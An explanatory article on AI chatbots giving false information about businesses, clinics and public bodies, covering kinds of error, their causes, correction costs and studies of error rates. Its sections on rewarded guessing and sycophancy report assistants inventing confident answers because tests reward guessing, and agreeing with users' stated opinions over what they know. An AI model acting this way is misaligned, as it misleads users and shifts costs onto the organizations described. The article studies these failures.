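# Chatbot misstatements about real organizations and who bears the cost of correcting them

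## What is a chatbot misstatement about an organization?

A chatbot misstatement about an organization is a false or misleading statement that an AI system makes about a particular business, clinic, charity or public office. For example, a chatbot might describe a discount that a shop never offered or a lawsuit that nobody filed. Such misstatements have become common because people now ask chatbots practical questions, such as whether a clinic is open on Saturday or an airline refunds a fare, and get a written answer instead of the list of links a search engine used to return. When the answer is wrong, the person who asked may waste a trip or lose money, and the organization has to deal with someone who expects something it does not provide.

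An assistant is any AI system that answers questions in its own words. *User experiences of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Search*, research for the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes two common forms. AI search chatbots, such as ChatGPT, hold a conversation and take follow-up questions. AI search summaries, such as Google's AI Overviews, give a direct answer above an ordinary page of search results. The chat window on a bank's website is also an assistant. Who runs the assistant matters a good deal to the organization that an answer describes.

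### Own chatbots and outside assistants

An organization's own chatbot is one it runs to answer its customers or citizens. Which? (2026), the British consumer association, gives two examples from telecoms, EE's AIMEE and Vodafone's tobi. In government, the UK Government Digital Service (GDS) launched GOV.UK Chat in May 2026 to answer questions on topics such as tax, driving and benefits from the government's 80,000 pages of guidance (GDS, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The organization does not have to build the chatbot itself. Comms Council UK (2026), a telecoms trade body, told Ofcom that third-party tools and platforms are a major route to adoption for smaller providers. Such a chatbot is still the provider's own, because the provider chose it, offers it to customers and can switch it off.

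An outside assistant belongs to one company and describes other organizations that have no control over it. ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews are outside assistants for nearly every organization.

Suppose a small clinic sees patients by appointment only, but an assistant tells a woman that it takes walk-in patients until six. If she reads this in the chat window on the clinic's website, she has good reason to treat it as a statement from the clinic. The clinic can look up the conversation, work out what went wrong, and correct the chatbot or take it down the same afternoon. The clinic also benefits from the chatbot, because it reduces the number of calls the receptionist has to take.

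If she read the same sentence in ChatGPT or an AI Overview, the clinic is in a much weaker position. It does not know that the conversation took place, has no access to the assistant's settings, and probably has no contract that would let it demand a change from the company that runs the assistant. Little changes for the patient. She has still made the journey with a sore finger, and she will very likely complain to the receptionist, the only person she can reach.

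### How many people use assistants

The Government Digital Service cites Ofcom figures showing that 54% of UK adults say they use AI tools, up from 31% a year before, and that 75% of online adults read AI-written search summaries at least sometimes. The 54% comes from a survey of 7,533 people aged 16 and over, which Ofcom ran between late September and late November 2025. Among 16- to 24-year-olds, the share was 79%. Ofcom cautions in *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) that changes in its method make this year's trends indicative only, so the 54% figure is more reliable than the increase from 31%.

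The headline of Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) gives a newer figure, from November 2026, of two thirds of adults. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the exact share as 64% of adults within the last six months. The 64% comes from a different survey with a different question than the 54%, so the difference between them is not a growth rate.

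All of these figures include people who use AI for tasks such as writing speeches and doing homework. Jackson (2026), in *Ofcom – 1 in 12 UK adults use AI to help manage their telecoms services*, reports that 23% of adult internet users had dealt with a business's own AI chatbot in the past twelve months, most often those of retailers (11%), followed by financial firms and utilities (8% each) and telecoms companies (6%). In the same research, 48% had used general tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, so about twice as many people use general tools as use businesses' chatbots, though some customers may not realise that a chat window runs on AI.

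The nearest evidence on questions about particular organizations is American. Murphy (2026), in *Local Consumer Review Survey 2026*, found for the marketing firm BrightLocal that AI tools had risen to third place as a source of local business recommendations. Tabuena, in *AI Tools Now Drive Almost Half of Local Business Discovery, BrightLocal Finds*, reports that 45% of a sample of 1,002 US adults used ChatGPT and other generative AI tools for this purpose, against 6% a year earlier. The 45% must be the share of people who use AI tools at all when looking for local businesses, perhaps alongside several other sources. The article's headline wrongly treats it as a share of all local business discovery, but Google has 71% and Facebook 49% in the same results, so the three total far more than 100%. A rise this steep in one year also needs confirmation from a source that does not sell marketing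 services. BrightLocal's figure covers requests for recommendations, such as a good plumber nearby, and does not count questions about a particular business, such as what one plumber charges.

Many people see AI answers without looking for them. ICT Business' *UK Users Are Turning to AI Search* reports Ofcom's finding that 30% of keyword searches now return an AI-supported response. Podcasting Today's *AI becoming part of search but trust remains with traditional engines* covers a YouGov survey of Britons in which 58% of online searchers sometimes chose to start with an AI assistant, but only 18% did so daily.

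### Kinds of misstatement

A fabrication is a claim with no basis in any source, such as when an assistant offers students 20% off at a gym that has never had a student rate. Technical writers usually call this a hallucination, though they also use the word for almost any false output. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes the typical form in customer service, where a chatbot lacks information and invents an answer that sounds like company policy.

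An overstatement exaggerates something true. For example, a charity might advise only tenants who face eviction, but a chatbot might describe it as giving free legal advice to anyone. This is harder to catch than an invented discount because a user who checks the charity's website will find legal advice mentioned there and may read no further.

Entity conflation means attaching facts about one organization to another with a similar name or trade. For example, if two dental practices in different towns are both called Park Dental, a chatbot might give a patient of one the other's prices. The prices are real but the answer is wrong, as Forrester (2026) points out about this kind of error in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*. LLM Listed's *AI assistants confuse one in 20 companies with an entirely different business* (2026) reports how often this happens, but it is a press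 release that also launches the firm's own remedy.

A stale fact was once true. A museum began closing on Mondays last spring, and the assistant still has it open all week.

The last kind, harmful omission, can occur even when every sentence in an answer is true. For example, an assistant might correctly give a food bank's address and Tuesday hours but leave out that visitors need a referral from a doctor or social worker, so someone makes the trip and goes home with nothing. Because every answer omits something, an omission is a misstatement only when the missing condition would have changed what the user did.

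These kinds differ in where the error came from, and readers often cannot tell them apart from the wording alone. The sentence about the walk-in clinic could be any of the first four. It is a fabrication if no source mentions walk-ins, an overstatement if the clinic takes them only for flu vaccinations, a conflation if another clinic across town takes them, and a stale fact if this clinic took them until last year. The receptionist hears the same complaint each time, but the remedies have little in common. For example, updating an old web page may correct a stale fact, but it will not correct a claim about a discount that was never on any page.

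### Where an answer comes from

An assistant's answer can draw on the model's weights and on retrieval. The weights are numbers set during training that encode what the model learned up to that time. If a clinic changes its hours after training, the weights cannot contain the new hours. In retrieval, the system fetches documents or records when the user asks a question and gives them to the model with the question. Many answers mix the two. For example, the clinic's address might come from a fetched page and a remark about walk-ins from the weights. Users seldom know which source they are reading, and researchers have trouble telling too. In qualitative research on AI search for Ofcom, YouGov could not determine with certainty whether participants were describing answers from live web pages or from the model's training alone.

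### The correction burden

Four parties have a stake in a misstatement: the assistant's maker, the organization it describes, that organization's frontline staff, and the user. Staff are listed separately because their interests are not identical to their employer's. A clinic receptionist, for example, has to deal with an angry patient whether the mistake came from the clinic's chatbot or from ChatGPT, and chose neither. When the chatbot is the organization's own, the organization also partly shares the maker's role because it put the assistant in front of the user, even if a supplier wrote the software.

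The correction burden is the time, money and goodwill that people spend on finding, explaining, honouring or removing a misstatement. It begins with detection, which is easy to overlook because the maker of an outside assistant does not tell the organization what users read. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, a reprint from The New York Times, describes how Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, detected one. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts and asked the former customers why. The customers had read in Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but no such lawsuit existed. If the staff had not asked, the company might have attributed the cancellations to the market.

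Somebody then has to explain the error to the person who believes it. Motor1's *AutoZone Worker Claims Product Is Sold Out* describes a TikTok video in which a worker at a car-parts shop told a customer that the shop did not carry a certain product. The customer left, then came back a few minutes later and insisted that AI had told him it did. This is one anecdote, and it took only a few minutes of the worker's day, but the worker had to argue against a source that the customer trusted more.

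An organization may instead honour the false promise, either to keep the customer or because it must. Customers of Stefanina's, a Missouri pizzeria, wanted specials that Google's AI had made up, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* a tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its own chatbot had misinformed about a fare. Other customers go elsewhere. Wolf River's legal complaint lists $388,000 in terminated contracts, and its chief executive says competitors have repeated the false claim to potential clients. Both the figure and the account come from the company, but it can at least name the contracts, whereas a clinic cannot count the patients who read something false about it and never called.

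The remaining work is trying to get the statement removed. Wolf River's executives first tried Google's error-reporting tools, without success, and then sued Google for defamation. A Google spokesman said the company acted quickly once it found out about the problem. The New York Times reported that a search for complaints about Wolf River still returned a version of the claim months after the suit began. Few organizations will ever sue over a misstatement, and it would be absurd to sue over a wrong closing time. Most of the work of correcting misstatements probably consists of short, unrecorded explanations at counters and on the phone.

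### Why economists would call it an externality

An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on someone who is not a party to it. When a person asks an outside assistant about a clinic, the transaction is between that person and the assistant's maker. The user gets an answer, and the maker gets a subscription fee, advertising revenue or at least a regular user. The clinic has no part in the exchange, but when the answer is wrong, its receptionist spends time dealing with it.

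The concept matters because economists expect too little effort to go into preventing a harm when the party best able to prevent it does not bear it. Suppose the walk-in error sends four people a week to the clinic, and each takes ten minutes of the receptionist's time, which adds up to about 35 hours a year. Suppose also that the maker could prevent the error with two hours of work. That work is clearly worth doing when everyone's time is counted, but the maker would spend the two hours and save none of the 35, so it has no reason to act if it considers only its own interests.

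An organization's own chatbot produces much less of an externality. The clinic chose the chatbot and saves money by using it, and it also pays the receptionist who deals with the mistakes, so it has both the motive and the means to compare the savings with the cost of correction. That comparison can still leave out the patient's loss, unless she complains, leaves or has a legal claim.

The maker of an outside assistant may bear more of the cost than the arithmetic suggests, because users who waste enough journeys may switch assistants. An assistant that describes the clinic correctly also sends it patients for free, a benefit to set against the cost. That is little help to a firm like Wolf River, because the benefit and the cost need not fall on the same organization.

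## Why do assistants get organizations wrong?

A language model writes by choosing likely words one after another, which can produce a false sentence about a clinic as smoothly as a true one. The model may have learned almost nothing about the clinic, confused it with another, or used an outdated page. Developers also have a reason to prefer a model that guesses to one that answers "I don't know," and users sometimes ask questions that assume a wrong answer. One error can have several of these causes.

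### Rare facts

A small firm appears on few web pages, so training leaves little about it in a model's weights. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when ten thousand did.

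People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest training documents, which suggests that obscure questions aren't inherently harder. Retraining a smaller model without the documents behind a sample of questions greatly reduced its accuracy on questions that originally had many documents. Accuracy hardly changed on questions that had few, because the original model already did badly on those.

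*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models did better mainly on questions about popular subjects, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular of the 14,000 questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and the far larger GPT-3 scored 19%.

Newer models do better but still miss many obscure facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on questions in seven tiers of obscurity, many of them about when an institution such as a university or museum was founded. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 83% across the tiers, but leading models scored only 22–28% on the hardest one. Li assigned the tiers by checking which of six reference models could answer each question, so the last tier is hard by design. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage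 points, but among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models scored almost no higher than older ones of the same size. An organization that runs its own chatbot on a small, cheap model should therefore not expect a newer small model to know many more obscure facts.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and rarity in one formula. They asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked more than 8,900 of the results. For the 16 models in their main analysis, this curve accounts for 60% of the variation in quality:

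quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. Because the two terms are added, a larger model can partly make up for a rarer topic. The proposed explanation is that a network has to store more facts than it has separate room for, so the facts interfere with one another, and one that appeared rarely in training leaves too weak a signal to stand out. The data fit this explanation but do not prove it.

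Some errors occur because a model has stored a fact but fails to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the Wikipedia passage up to that fact and letting it continue, and tested recall by asking ordinary questions. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of rare facts, which came from the least visited pages, and 99.5% of popular facts, which came from the most visited. When it answered directly, however, it recalled only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Letting it reason before answering raised recall by 20 points for the rare facts and 11 points for the popular ones.

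That is encouraging for subjects with a Wikipedia page, but small businesses such as nail salons generally don't have one. Li's hardest questions, which include computer scientists with only 10 to 50 citations, are a better guide to how models handle obscure subjects, and storing the facts still seems to be a problem there. Models also differ. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5 was the most accurate at every level of popularity, while the Llama and Qwen models showed roughly a twofold gap between frequent and rare subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026), which compares GPT-5.4 with two open models, also found that the effect of popularity depends on the model.

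If a user asks when a family bakery opened and the model's weights contain nothing about it, the honest answer is "I don't know". *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that models frequently produce a fluent false statement instead. For the bakery, a model might give 1987 as the founding year, even though no source does.

### Filling in from the type of business

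A model that has learned little about a particular clinic can still answer with what clinics usually offer, because it has learned a great deal about clinics in general. Mallen and colleagues saw a simple version of this when they asked models for the colour of something. The models often gave the most common answer, such as red.

Suppose seven out of ten gyms give students a discount. A model with no other information about a particular gym will be right 70% of the time if it always says there is a discount, which looks like decent performance to its maker. But it will be wrong about the other three gyms every time. Guessing from an organization's type therefore does the most harm to organizations that differ from others of their type, such as a clinic that doesn't take walk-ins or a museum that closes on Mondays.

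A model can fill in a typical detail even when it has been given a record that contradicts it. *LEMON* (2026) reproduces an example in which Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two small models from 2023, had to describe The Lark, a restaurant in Santa Barbara, using only a supplied record. The record showed the restaurant closed on Mondays, but both models wrote that it opened from Monday to Sunday. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), a more recent model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, made a comparable mistake when it listed a restaurant called La Mimosa as closed on Thursdays, although the data it had fetched showed it open. Filling in typical details explains the error about The Lark quite well, since many restaurants open daily, but it explains the one about La Mimosa less well, because Thursday is an unusual day to close.

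### Rewarded guessing

None of this would do much harm if models abstained whenever they were unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives a two-part explanation of why they often do not.

The first part concerns pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text. The proof compares writing a valid sentence with the easier task of judging whether a given sentence is valid. A model that cannot tell true statements from plausible false ones will also write false ones. Its error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in judging, minus correction terms that are small in the relevant cases. This result holds even if every training document is true.

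The result applies most strongly to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A small clinic's phone number or first-visit fee is a lot like a birthday, because a model couldn't work it out from anything else about the clinic.

The second part explains why later training does not remove the errors. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and −t/(1−t) for a wrong answer, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A model with confidence p that its answer is right can expect this score if it answers:

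p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) is greater than 0. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So t is the confidence above which answering is the better choice. If wrong answers carry no penalty, t is 0 and answering is better however low the model's confidence is.

Suppose an assistant is 60% confident that a clinic takes walk-in patients.

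| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if it answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

Most tests of language models score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. They propose that the main tests penalize wrong answers and state in each question how confident a model should be before answering, because a separate test for hallucination would have little influence alongside all the others.

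The argument shows that guessing is the best strategy on such tests. It does not show how much of the guessing in real products comes from developers' efforts to score well on them. The large differences between current models do suggest that makers have considerable control over it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test by an independent firm, asks factual questions in fields such as business, law and health. The firm publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

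incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, not among all its answers. In autumn 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. The next lowest was 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, so a model does not need to be large to abstain.

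The most accurate model on a test can still guess often. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the firm's description implies, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is roughly 57% of the 21% it did not get right. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5, so a model still gains on average by answering when it is 51% confident. The questions are not about local firms, so these rates indicate how readily a model guesses, not how often it is wrong about a local organization such as a clinic.

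### Entity conflation

A model turns the words of a question into lists of numbers, then adjusts those numbers layer by layer based on the surrounding words. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) traces what happens to a name that two things share. In Llama-2 7B, the numbers for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state start out mixed together. By the eighth layer, the context has separated them clearly, raising a score on which 1 means perfect separation from 0.38 to 0.87.

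If a patient asks what Park Dental charges for a filling but doesn't name a town, the chatbot has almost no context to tell the two practices of that name apart. Smith and colleagues describe a kind of interference that would make this worse for the less well-known practice, citing earlier findings that facts which appear often in training suppress related facts which appear rarely. The chatbot would therefore tend to give the price from the practice with more pages about it, whichever one the patient meant.

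Professional question writers also leave out the context. Li tried to avoid names that could refer to more than one person or thing, but an automatic check still flagged 89 of the 1,400 questions, nearly all for this reason. The flagged questions were mostly in the harder tiers. This is a problem for small organizations, whose names often combine a surname or a street with a trade.

Two things can be conflated even when their names differ. *GPTKB Studio* (2026), a tool that extracts a model's knowledge into a database, attaches a description to every name because a system that identifies things only by name merges different ones. Even with descriptions, some merges are wrong. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) gives the example of GSettings and dconf, two pieces of Linux software that work together but have quite different names. An assistant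 could confuse two solar installers in the same state in a similar way.

Retrieval can also cause a model to confuse two organizations, because a search can return pages about both and the model may combine them. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* covers a Munich case in which an AI Overview confused two publishers with other companies suspected of fraud. Google appears to have made the same kind of mistake when it linked Wolf River Electric to a lawsuit.

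### Stale and conflicting pages

A model misses changes made after its training, and it may also repeat an old fact when a newer one was already public. Suppose a clinic moved shortly before training ended and updated its own website, but eleven online directories still gave the old address. If a model's accuracy depends on how many documents support a fact, as Kandpal and colleagues found, the model is more likely to give the old address.

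The experiments on rare facts reveal little about this problem because researchers usually pick facts that do not change. Calderon and colleagues, for example, excluded anything that might change over time. That leaves out opening hours, prices, staff and waiting times, which are most of what people want to know about an organization.

Public records also disagree with one another. When Li drew candidate questions about obscure subjects from Wikidata, a free public database, between 33% and 46% of one varied group of questions failed an independent check against the web. Either the database or the web page could have been wrong in those cases, and an assistant that finds the same disagreement has no obvious way to settle it. If it reads "closed Monday" on a museum's website and "open daily" in a business listing, it may repeat whichever it read last.

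Phoning the organization can settle such a disagreement. *DuIVRS-2* (2026) describes an automated system that calls businesses to confirm details such as their names and opening hours for digital maps. Such a system would be less necessary if web pages were reliable. The calls also shift a little of the correction work to whoever answers the phone.

### Leading questions

There is only weak evidence that a question like "does this clinic take walk-ins?" makes an assistant more likely to say yes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on questions about legal texts, sometimes with two neutral options ("valid" or "void") and sometimes in a yes/no form. In English, the yes/no form increased the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. When the question became "do you disagree?", all but one of the models still leaned towards "no",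 although "no" now meant agreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. The models were older and were given the text, so they did not have to recall anything, but the result is still evidence against a general habit of saying yes.

A question that assumes the false fact, such as "What are the clinic's walk-in hours?" when the clinic has none, is more dangerous. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, each worded at five levels, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations supporting the claim. Models that reason before answering, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to challenge 26–42% of false claims on average, and 37–70% at the strongest level. They did slightly better than the same models without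 reasoning, but they took a neutral position less often, so their wrong answers were more decisive. Few patients demand an article with citations about a clinic's walk-in hours, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably nearer the lower figures.

*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on invented terms and entities, comes closer to comparing questions about whether something exists with questions about what it is. Mistral 7B treated the inventions as real 23% of the time when asked whether they existed, but 51% of the time when asked what they meant. For Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 10% and 14%, and the rate fell to 1% when the question asked for a date, so questions that assume something false don't all have the same effect.

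Models also have trouble noticing a false assumption even when asked to look for it. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used real questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false premise. When asked directly whether the premise was sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave an average score of 0.93 to sound questions and 0.84 to the others. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found a large difference between two comparable small models. One that runs on users' own devices made up an answer to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, about 43 points more than Gemma. The on-device model could decline to answer, and did so for the other 31%.

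Users sometimes add their own opinion, such as "I'm sure you do walk-ins". *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reviews earlier findings that a user's opinion can override a model's learned knowledge, and that first-person opinions do this more than opinions attributed to someone else. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to agree with the user.

Evidence is mixed on whether loaded search terms skew the answers. In the Munich case, a search for a publisher's name plus "scam", a word Google's autocomplete suggested, produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". The Overview had also confused the publisher with other companies, so it is unclear how much the word "scam" contributed. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) tested whether the sentiment of answers matched that of queries and found no evidence of bias. Its queries were about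 pregnancy and baby care, where there is plenty of settled advice, whereas a search about a small firm may turn up nothing except the accusation.

### What retrieval can and cannot fix

Retrieval helps most with rare facts. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare subjects. Mallen and colleagues found that a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a search system beat unaided GPT-3 on the 4,000 least popular questions, although retrieved text sometimes misled large models about popular subjects. For a small clinic, one accurate page that search systems can find may matter more than the size of the model.

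Retrieval can also supply facts that changed after training, if someone has updated the page. If a clinic's website still shows last year's hours, the assistant will repeat them with a link that makes them look reliable.

Confusion between organizations is harder to fix because the system has to find the right organization before reading about it. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested models on matching a name to the right Wikipedia entry. Searching raised one reasoning model's accuracy by 3.8% overall and by 18.8% on subjects with sparse records. In the full system, failed searches accounted for 72% of the remaining errors. A model can also search for the wrong term. In an example from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a model asked about MCP, the technical standard Model Context Protocol, might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

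Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that a test with no penalty for wrong answers still rewards guessing when a search fails to settle the question. Searches about organizations will often fail this way, because organizations seldom publish what they do not do. A clinic's website lists its services and hours but may never mention that it has no walk-in service. If a patient asks for the walk-in hours, the assistant searches for something that no page about the clinic contains, and the closest match may well be the website of another clinic that does take walk-ins.

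## How often are assistants wrong about organizations?

Error rates published in 2026 range from 0% to about a third, partly because researchers test different assistants, ask different questions and count different things. Some count business profiles with wrong details, some count wrong claims within answers, and others count answers with at least one error. A few count doctors or charities that do not exist.

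Suppose someone asks an assistant 100 questions about clinics. It declines 30 and answers 70, and each answer makes five claims. Seven answers contain one false claim each. Another 14 contain nothing false but leave out something a patient would need to know, such as that the clinic only sees county residents.

| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| False claims, out of all claims | 7 ÷ 350 | 2% |
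| Answers with a false claim, out of all questions | 7 ÷ 100 | 7% |
| Answers with a false claim, out of questions answered | 7 ÷ 70 | 10% |
| Answers with a false claim or a harmful omission, out of questions answered | 21 ÷ 70 | 30% |

All four rates describe the same assistant on the same day, and any of them could appear in a headline. The rate also depends on which questions are asked. An assistant that gives the correct address for every large hospital may still usually be wrong about what a new physiotherapist charges for a first visit.

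Nearly all the tests below are of outside assistants or the models behind them, so they provide little evidence of how often an organization's own chatbot misleads its customers.

### Chain stores and their branches

The largest test of business details is SOCi's *The 2026 Local Visibility Index* (2026). SOCi sells software that helps chains manage their business listings, so it benefits if chains worry about inaccurate listings. The index covers 2,751 American brands, most of them with 50 or more branches, and a sample of about 350,000 locations. SOCi compared the details three assistants gave for these businesses with those on Google Maps. Profiles were accurate 68.3% of the time on ChatGPT, 68.0% on Perplexity and 100% on Gemini.

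Gemini's 100% score is circular because Gemini takes its local information from Google Maps, which SOCi also used as its answer key, according to a note in the index. If a shop changes its hours but forgets to update Google, SOCi counts Gemini as right for repeating the old hours and ChatGPT as wrong if it gives the new ones from the shop's own website. Gemini's true accuracy is therefore almost certainly below 100%, and ChatGPT's may be somewhat above 68%.

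SOCi also does not define an accurate profile. It mentions wrong addresses, opening hours and contact details, but does not say which fields it checked or whether one wrong field makes the whole profile inaccurate. If a profile has four fields and each is right 91% of the time, independently of the others, all four will be right in about 69% of profiles (0.91⁴). The same headline figure could therefore mean that a third of phone numbers are wrong or that about one detail in eleven is.

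The number of AI answers behind the 68% is also uncertain. To measure how often assistants recommend a business, SOCi asked each assistant for ten businesses of a given type in a given area and checked whether a particular branch appeared in the first five. ChatGPT recommended only 1.2% of the 350,000 locations by this measure. If SOCi checked details only for those locations, the sample was about 4,200.

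Accuracy varied by industry. Perplexity had accurate profiles for 76% of restaurants but 63% of financial firms, while ChatGPT stayed near 70% for both. Accuracy also varied between brands in ways that good record-keeping does not explain. Batteries Plus Bulbs, which SOCi describes as one of the best-managed retailers, had 99% complete profiles on Google, yet ChatGPT's profiles of its shops were accurate only 58% of the time, compared with an average of 69% for retailers.

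SOCi tested only chains, which have a head office that can keep hundreds of records up to date. An independent bakery has no head office to do this, and fewer web pages mention it, so assistants could well get its details wrong more often.

### One company's answers about itself

Seer Interactive, an American marketing agency, found a much lower rate when it tested what assistants said about it. For *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time* (2026), it put 1,562 questions to six assistants between May 1 and June 9, 2026, and scored 28,123 responses. The questions covered 87 facts and descriptions, including the agency's founding year, offices, executives, and the services it does and does not offer.

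On average, 66% of responses were accurate, 2.8% were inaccurate and 31.2% gave no answer. Among responses that gave an answer, 95.9% were accurate. The assistants rank differently depending on whether non-answers are counted. Claude had the lowest overall accuracy, 52.6%, because it gave no answer 46% of the time, but it was right 98% of the time when it did answer. AI Overviews had the highest share of wrong responses, 5.7%, compared with 1.1% for Claude and 1.3% for ChatGPT.

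The assistants were probably much less cautious than the 31% non-answer rate suggests. Seer describes non-answers as cases where the assistant declined or told the user to check with the company, but the category also includes answers that left Seer out. It covers 80% of the questions that compared Seer with other agencies. In Seer's example, the assistants were asked about digital marketing firms based in Philadelphia and gave a long list of names without Seer on it. On questions directly about the company, such as where it has its headquarters, 90.4% of responses were accurate, so wrong answers and non-answers together came to less than 10%.

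The most common error in the study, with 223 wrong responses, was outdated information about a San Diego office that Seer has closed. Another 109 responses credited the agency with services it does not offer, such as reputation management, and 85 gave the wrong number of staff. The inaccuracy rate of 2.8% implies roughly 790 wrong responses in total, so about one in seven were errors about services. Seer does not report how many of its questions were about services it lacks, so the error rate for those questions is unknown.

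Seer is close to a best case. It has an unusually large web presence for a firm of its kind. The assistants cited more than 9,000 different websites, and 35% of all citations were to the agency's own site. Seer also sells advice on how to appear in AI answers, and it scored the responses itself. It counted a response as accurate when the response supported the "desired brand attribute," which is a reasonable test for a founding year but a lenient one for a company's reputation. The scorers checked one attribute at a time, so an answer could name the right headquarters, get something else wrong and still pass.

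One error prompted the study. Assistants kept telling people that Seer had a high turnover of account managers. The agency found the claim by chance and traced it to a single client review from 2018.

### AI Overviews

*German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) discusses the Munich ruling alongside a recent study that found AI Overviews regularly gave incorrect information and stated facts their sources did not support. This description matches a test that Oumi, which makes tools for building AI models, ran at the request of The New York Times.

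Oumi searched Google for more than 4,000 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions. When an AI Overview appeared, one model judged whether it contained the right answer, and a second, built by Oumi, checked every claim in the Overview against the passages it linked to. In early 2026, about 91% of Overviews had the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by their links. The links supported 67% of individual claims.

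The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy improved when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

*AI and Elections* (2026), by the American elections group States United, cites the same study and calls the 37% and 56% "error rates," but every answer in that calculation was correct. For example, an AI Overview might correctly state that a museum opens at ten but link to a page that never mentions the hours. This is a problem because the user cannot check the claim from the link, but the user still has the right opening time.

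The 91% could also overstate the Overviews' accuracy, because it covers only the point the question asked about. An Overview that gives the right founding year for a hospital and then adds a false sentence about its emergency department counts as correct. So some of the unsupported claims may well be false, but Oumi did not measure how many.

Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some of the official answers were wrong. It prefers a smaller set that its own staff have checked. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about 3% of each other. That answers the objection about wrong answers fairly well, but not the one about real searches, because the smaller set consists of the same kind of trivia. The answers to such questions rarely change, unlike a clinic's hours and fees.

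Oumi's method raises some smaller doubts. Oumi dropped questions when it could not find the exact passage that an Overview cited. Google's system may also have read more of each page than the passage it showed, so some claims that looked unsupported may have had a source. Oumi's published example of checking the second model by hand covered only 25 accurate Overviews.

### Government guidance

Assistants are easier to test on public services than on shops, because a government publishes its rules in one place. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 22,066 questions and answers, built from the British government's website, gov.uk, on topics such as benefits, tax, immigration and childcare.

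The researchers used a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to write questions about each of 2,781 pages. The questions imitate Reddit posts asking for advice, and each comes from an imagined person with a given age, education, income and part of the UK. The same model wrote a reference answer from the text of the page. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 question-and-answer pairs. The researchers then put 7,355 of the questions to seven models, and a sample of 500 to four ChatGPT models. None of the models could search the web, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

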